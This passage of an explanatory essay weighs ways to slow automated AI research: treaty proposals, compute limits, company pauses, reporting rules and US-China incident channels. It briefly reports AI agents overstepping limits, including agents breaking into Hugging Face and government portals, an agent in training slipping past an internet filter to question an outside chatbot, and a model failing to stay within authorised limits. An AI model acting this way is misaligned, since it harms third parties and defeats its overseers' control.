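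Chip smuggling could prevent an agreement even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted one. If the Chinese government doesn't know where the smuggled chips are, it can't prove that they aren't being used in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

Other countries matter more in MIRI's plan than in AI Futures Project's Plan A because MIRI's halt would have to last longer. Several decades would give those countries time to build their own chip industries. In its draft, MIRI estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, with no enforcement elsewhere, another country would catch up with today's best models in perhaps a couple of years. MIRI's agreement would offer members security and access to permitted AI, and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI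 chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites. In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for data centres and a share of the wealth, but Alexander regards their agreement as almost optional because they can do so little alone.

### Regulating at home first

Richard Ngo, a writer on AI, criticised Plan A for assuming that the United States can't regulate its companies until China does the same. Kokotajlo now largely agrees. He has since said he wishes the plan had begun with the United States regulating at home, then negotiating if China raced ahead.

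Kokotajlo would start with his rule limiting research and training to 20% of an AI company's compute. He thinks research and training now take about half, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% or 50%. This is consistent with the table above. Cutting research compute from half to a fifth is a 60% reduction, which would slow progress by about 24% if α is 0.3 and 47% if it is 0.7. The rule would need few inspectors, and customers might pay a little less because more chips would be available to serve them. Kokotajlo also wants Congress or the Supreme Court to oversee the president's new powers over AI.

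He expects the rule to slow China as well, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. MIRI is less hopeful about the United States acting alone. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into a complete American pause. Both views could be right, since a Chinese company could catch up quickly by copying and then slow down once it had nobody left to copy. But Chinese companies might keep advancing on their own after the United States lost its lead, and no American president would want to take that risk.

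Among these proposals, the compute rule seems the easiest to adopt, and it would give regulators some practice before they had to check compliance with a treaty. It would be weakest against automated research hidden among customers' requests.

### How much each plan depends on force

Hendrycks and colleagues built MAIM on the threat of sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja treat that threat as indispensable even for a treaty.

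MIRI's draft agreement relies on deterrence as well as cooperation. Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions but can escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Moving chips to known locations makes them easier to disable, which the authors expect to improve deterrence. They would enforce the agreement even against countries that never signed it, because they consider one uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests that this threat would be credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China.

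Chan and colleagues leave decisions about the use of force to governments. Courts and regulators could enforce Kokotajlo's domestic rule on their own, as long as the United States is willing to act without other countries.

Plan A openly depends on force, but in a form both governments would accept beforehand. Under MAIM, a saboteur has to find the right data centre, break into it or bomb it, and hope the damage lasts. Under Plan A, each side would already know where the other's new chips were and have a way to disable them. This should make a war less likely, but the chips could be disabled only once. Afterwards, both countries would still have their older chips and a decade of published algorithms, and only the threat of sabotage would stop either from racing.

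## Slowing down without a treaty

Companies and governments can act on automated research without an international agreement. Companies can hold back voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026. A government can require companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, and rival governments can warn each other of accidents. By late November 2026, these efforts had produced several short delays and a little more information, but no lasting limit on automated research.

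### When a company slows down alone

A company that pauses to prevent an accident loses revenue and perhaps its place in the race, but much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. Suppose that continuing with a faulty system carries a 10% chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm to the world, including 100 to the company. A pause that removes the risk is worth 10 units to the company, so it will pause alone if pausing costs it only 5. If making the system safe takes ten times as long and costs 50, the company will continue, even though the world would be 50 units better off if it stopped.

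Much of a company's loss from a long pause comes from customers and staff moving to competitors. If all the leading companies stopped together, each company's loss might fall from 50 to 8, and each would then prefer to stop. But any of them could gain by secretly continuing, so they would need a way to check on one another.

The pauses of 2026 look like the kind that require little sacrifice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training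 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

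This pause is the most relevant to automated research because OpenAI's wording mentioned tools. An AI system that can't run code can't do experiments, so if OpenAI kept to that wording, its best models stopped doing most of their research work. Older models could have continued doing theirs.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Cancelling a release costs a company sales but does not necessarily slow its research, because the company could still use the model internally to help build the next one.

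OpenAI paused after failures in its own systems that it could hardly ignore. An intelligence explosion might give no such warning, since the company would see its research speeding up and count that as success. The pauses were also short compared with the acceleration they would have to prevent. In Chan and colleagues' growth example, stopping all research for two weeks would delay the tenfold point from about 17 months to 17 and a half. Still, the pauses show that a large developer can stop important work within days, an ability that any regulator or treaty would depend on.

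### Waiting for the others

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

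This is the pause in the example where a company has the most to lose, because its rivals are close. But AI companies have had only short leads over one another since GPT-4, so a promise with that exception might rarely require anyone to stop.

How a company measures its lead also matters. In the growth example, a lead that stays at six months becomes a far larger gap in capability as research accelerates. A company that measured its lead in months would see no change, while one that measured it in capability might not consider its lead large enough to pause until the acceleration was almost over.

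In September, two months after the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

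Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

These responses are roughly what the example predicts. Letting evaluators in barely slows a company, so two companies offered to do it, but neither offered to limit its pace on its own. Meta's reluctance is a serious obstacle, because if one large company keeps going, all the others lose more ground by stopping. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so they would probably want government permission first. Chinese developers, about four to eight months behind, would still be free to catch up.

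Opinions inside Meta may differ. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the risk of losing control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path", but his essay doesn't commit Meta to anything.

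### What governments can see inside a company

A government that wanted to slow automated research would first need to know how much of it was happening. Chan and colleagues find that the reporting rules in force or about to take effect either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI systems in their own research or don't specify which figures companies must report. The rules they cite include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

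California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents. But they don't have to report what share of their research is done by AI, and a speedup in that research does not count as an incident.

Anthropic's 26% figure and OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern are both voluntary disclosures. Each company chose its own measure and could stop publishing it if the results became embarrassing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and independent auditors.

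| What the government wants to know | What companies might report |
|---|---|
| Whether an intelligence explosion is likely | How R&D spending divides between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers |
| Whether one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI systems make, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient |
| Whether people are still in control | How the company decides to use its systems more widely, which important research decisions involve them, and what has gone wrong |

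The spending figures would also help settle whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went to research, but companies already have the real numbers.

A report every three months would be too slow near the end of an acceleration. In the growth example with r at 1.39, research runs at 2.7 times its starting pace after 12 months, 4.8 times after 15 and 19 times after 18. A regulator who received reports on those dates would not learn that research had passed ten times its starting pace until it had reached 19 times. The equation is unreliable that far out, but any process that keeps accelerating will eventually change too much between fixed reporting dates. It would be safer to make companies report as soon as an indicator passes an agreed level.

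Reports also rely on the company to describe itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider having independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and with the federal agency that supervises national banks. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose systems are best at AI research. Such an inspector could see much the same things as the evaluators Amodei proposes, but the company couldn't ask her to leave, and her agency could have the power to act on her findings.

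The White House chose a weaker measure, an accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

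The accord could still add something, because it includes Meta, which had seen no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and because an outside auditor might see uses of AI that no law requires a company to disclose. The value of the audits would depend on whether auditors examine internal research and whether they tell the government what they find. An auditor whom the company chose and paid would also have a reason to avoid unfavorable conclusions. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may automate its research.

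VOA reports that Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Any such law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### How rivals can warn each other

Confidence-building measures make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting what the rival may build. Besides incident reports and war games, Chan and colleagues recommend norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion.

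An incident channel depends on companies first reporting to their own governments. Paul Triolo expects each government to need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or something equally critical, she thinks the message should quickly reach both leaders.

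Governments can use the channel to explain an incident only after the company involved has worked out what happened. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government could have told Beijing nothing useful during the week OpenAI took to trace the attack. Such an incident is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

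A message may also fail to convince. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in isn't a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese officials trace a break-in at a power company to an American AI developer, and think an accident and an attack equally likely. The US government then says it was an accident. If an innocent government would always say this and a guilty one would say it nine times out of ten, the message should lower the officials' estimate of the chance that it was an attack only from 50% to 47%.

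Suppose the US government also shuts down the agents while Chinese engineers watch, and hands over their records. If a guilty government would do that only one time in ten, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to 9%. Such evidence is much more convincing than reassurance, but the records might contain a company's secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

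Sharing warning indicators would go further, because governments would exchange figures before anything had gone wrong. They might report, for example, the share of research that AI systems do or how quickly algorithms are improving. Domestic reporting has to come first, because governments can't share figures they don't collect. Sharing could also frighten a rival, which may conclude that it has to act soon if it learns that American companies have automated 99% of their research.

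In a joint exercise, officials from both countries would work through an invented crisis and find out where they misread each other. They might discover that one side mistook the other's emergency shutdown for preparation for an attack. In AI Futures Project's war games, when players agreed to a shutdown, they usually did so too late, so it could help real officials to practise deciding earlier.

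### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have started on the first of these measures. On 20 September 2026, during trade talks in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider economic and trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

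Trump expected no new AI guardrails from his summit with Xi Jinping. He said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this public stance with the dialogue that officials had just held.

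At the summit, the United States and China nevertheless agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". The White House used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text used "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term.

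Trump made clear that the agreement was not a slowdown. The day after the summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press reported. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

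Over the summer, Xi said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. His statements don't show that China would accept a limit on its own research, but they make it hard to believe that its position is the same as Trump's.

The Chinese government gave few details about what would happen next. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

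In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Tests before release would help against many kinds of misuse, but they could come too late for automated research, since companies use their systems for research before releasing them.

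Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more decisions than in November 2024, when the two governments affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not apply to AI research. VOA reported that the new understanding appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

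In its summary of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. It described this as the second round, after one in September led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. On 24 November, Caixin still described the exchange as due that month.

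Even a successful round of talks would probably have produced modest results. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that present relations allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
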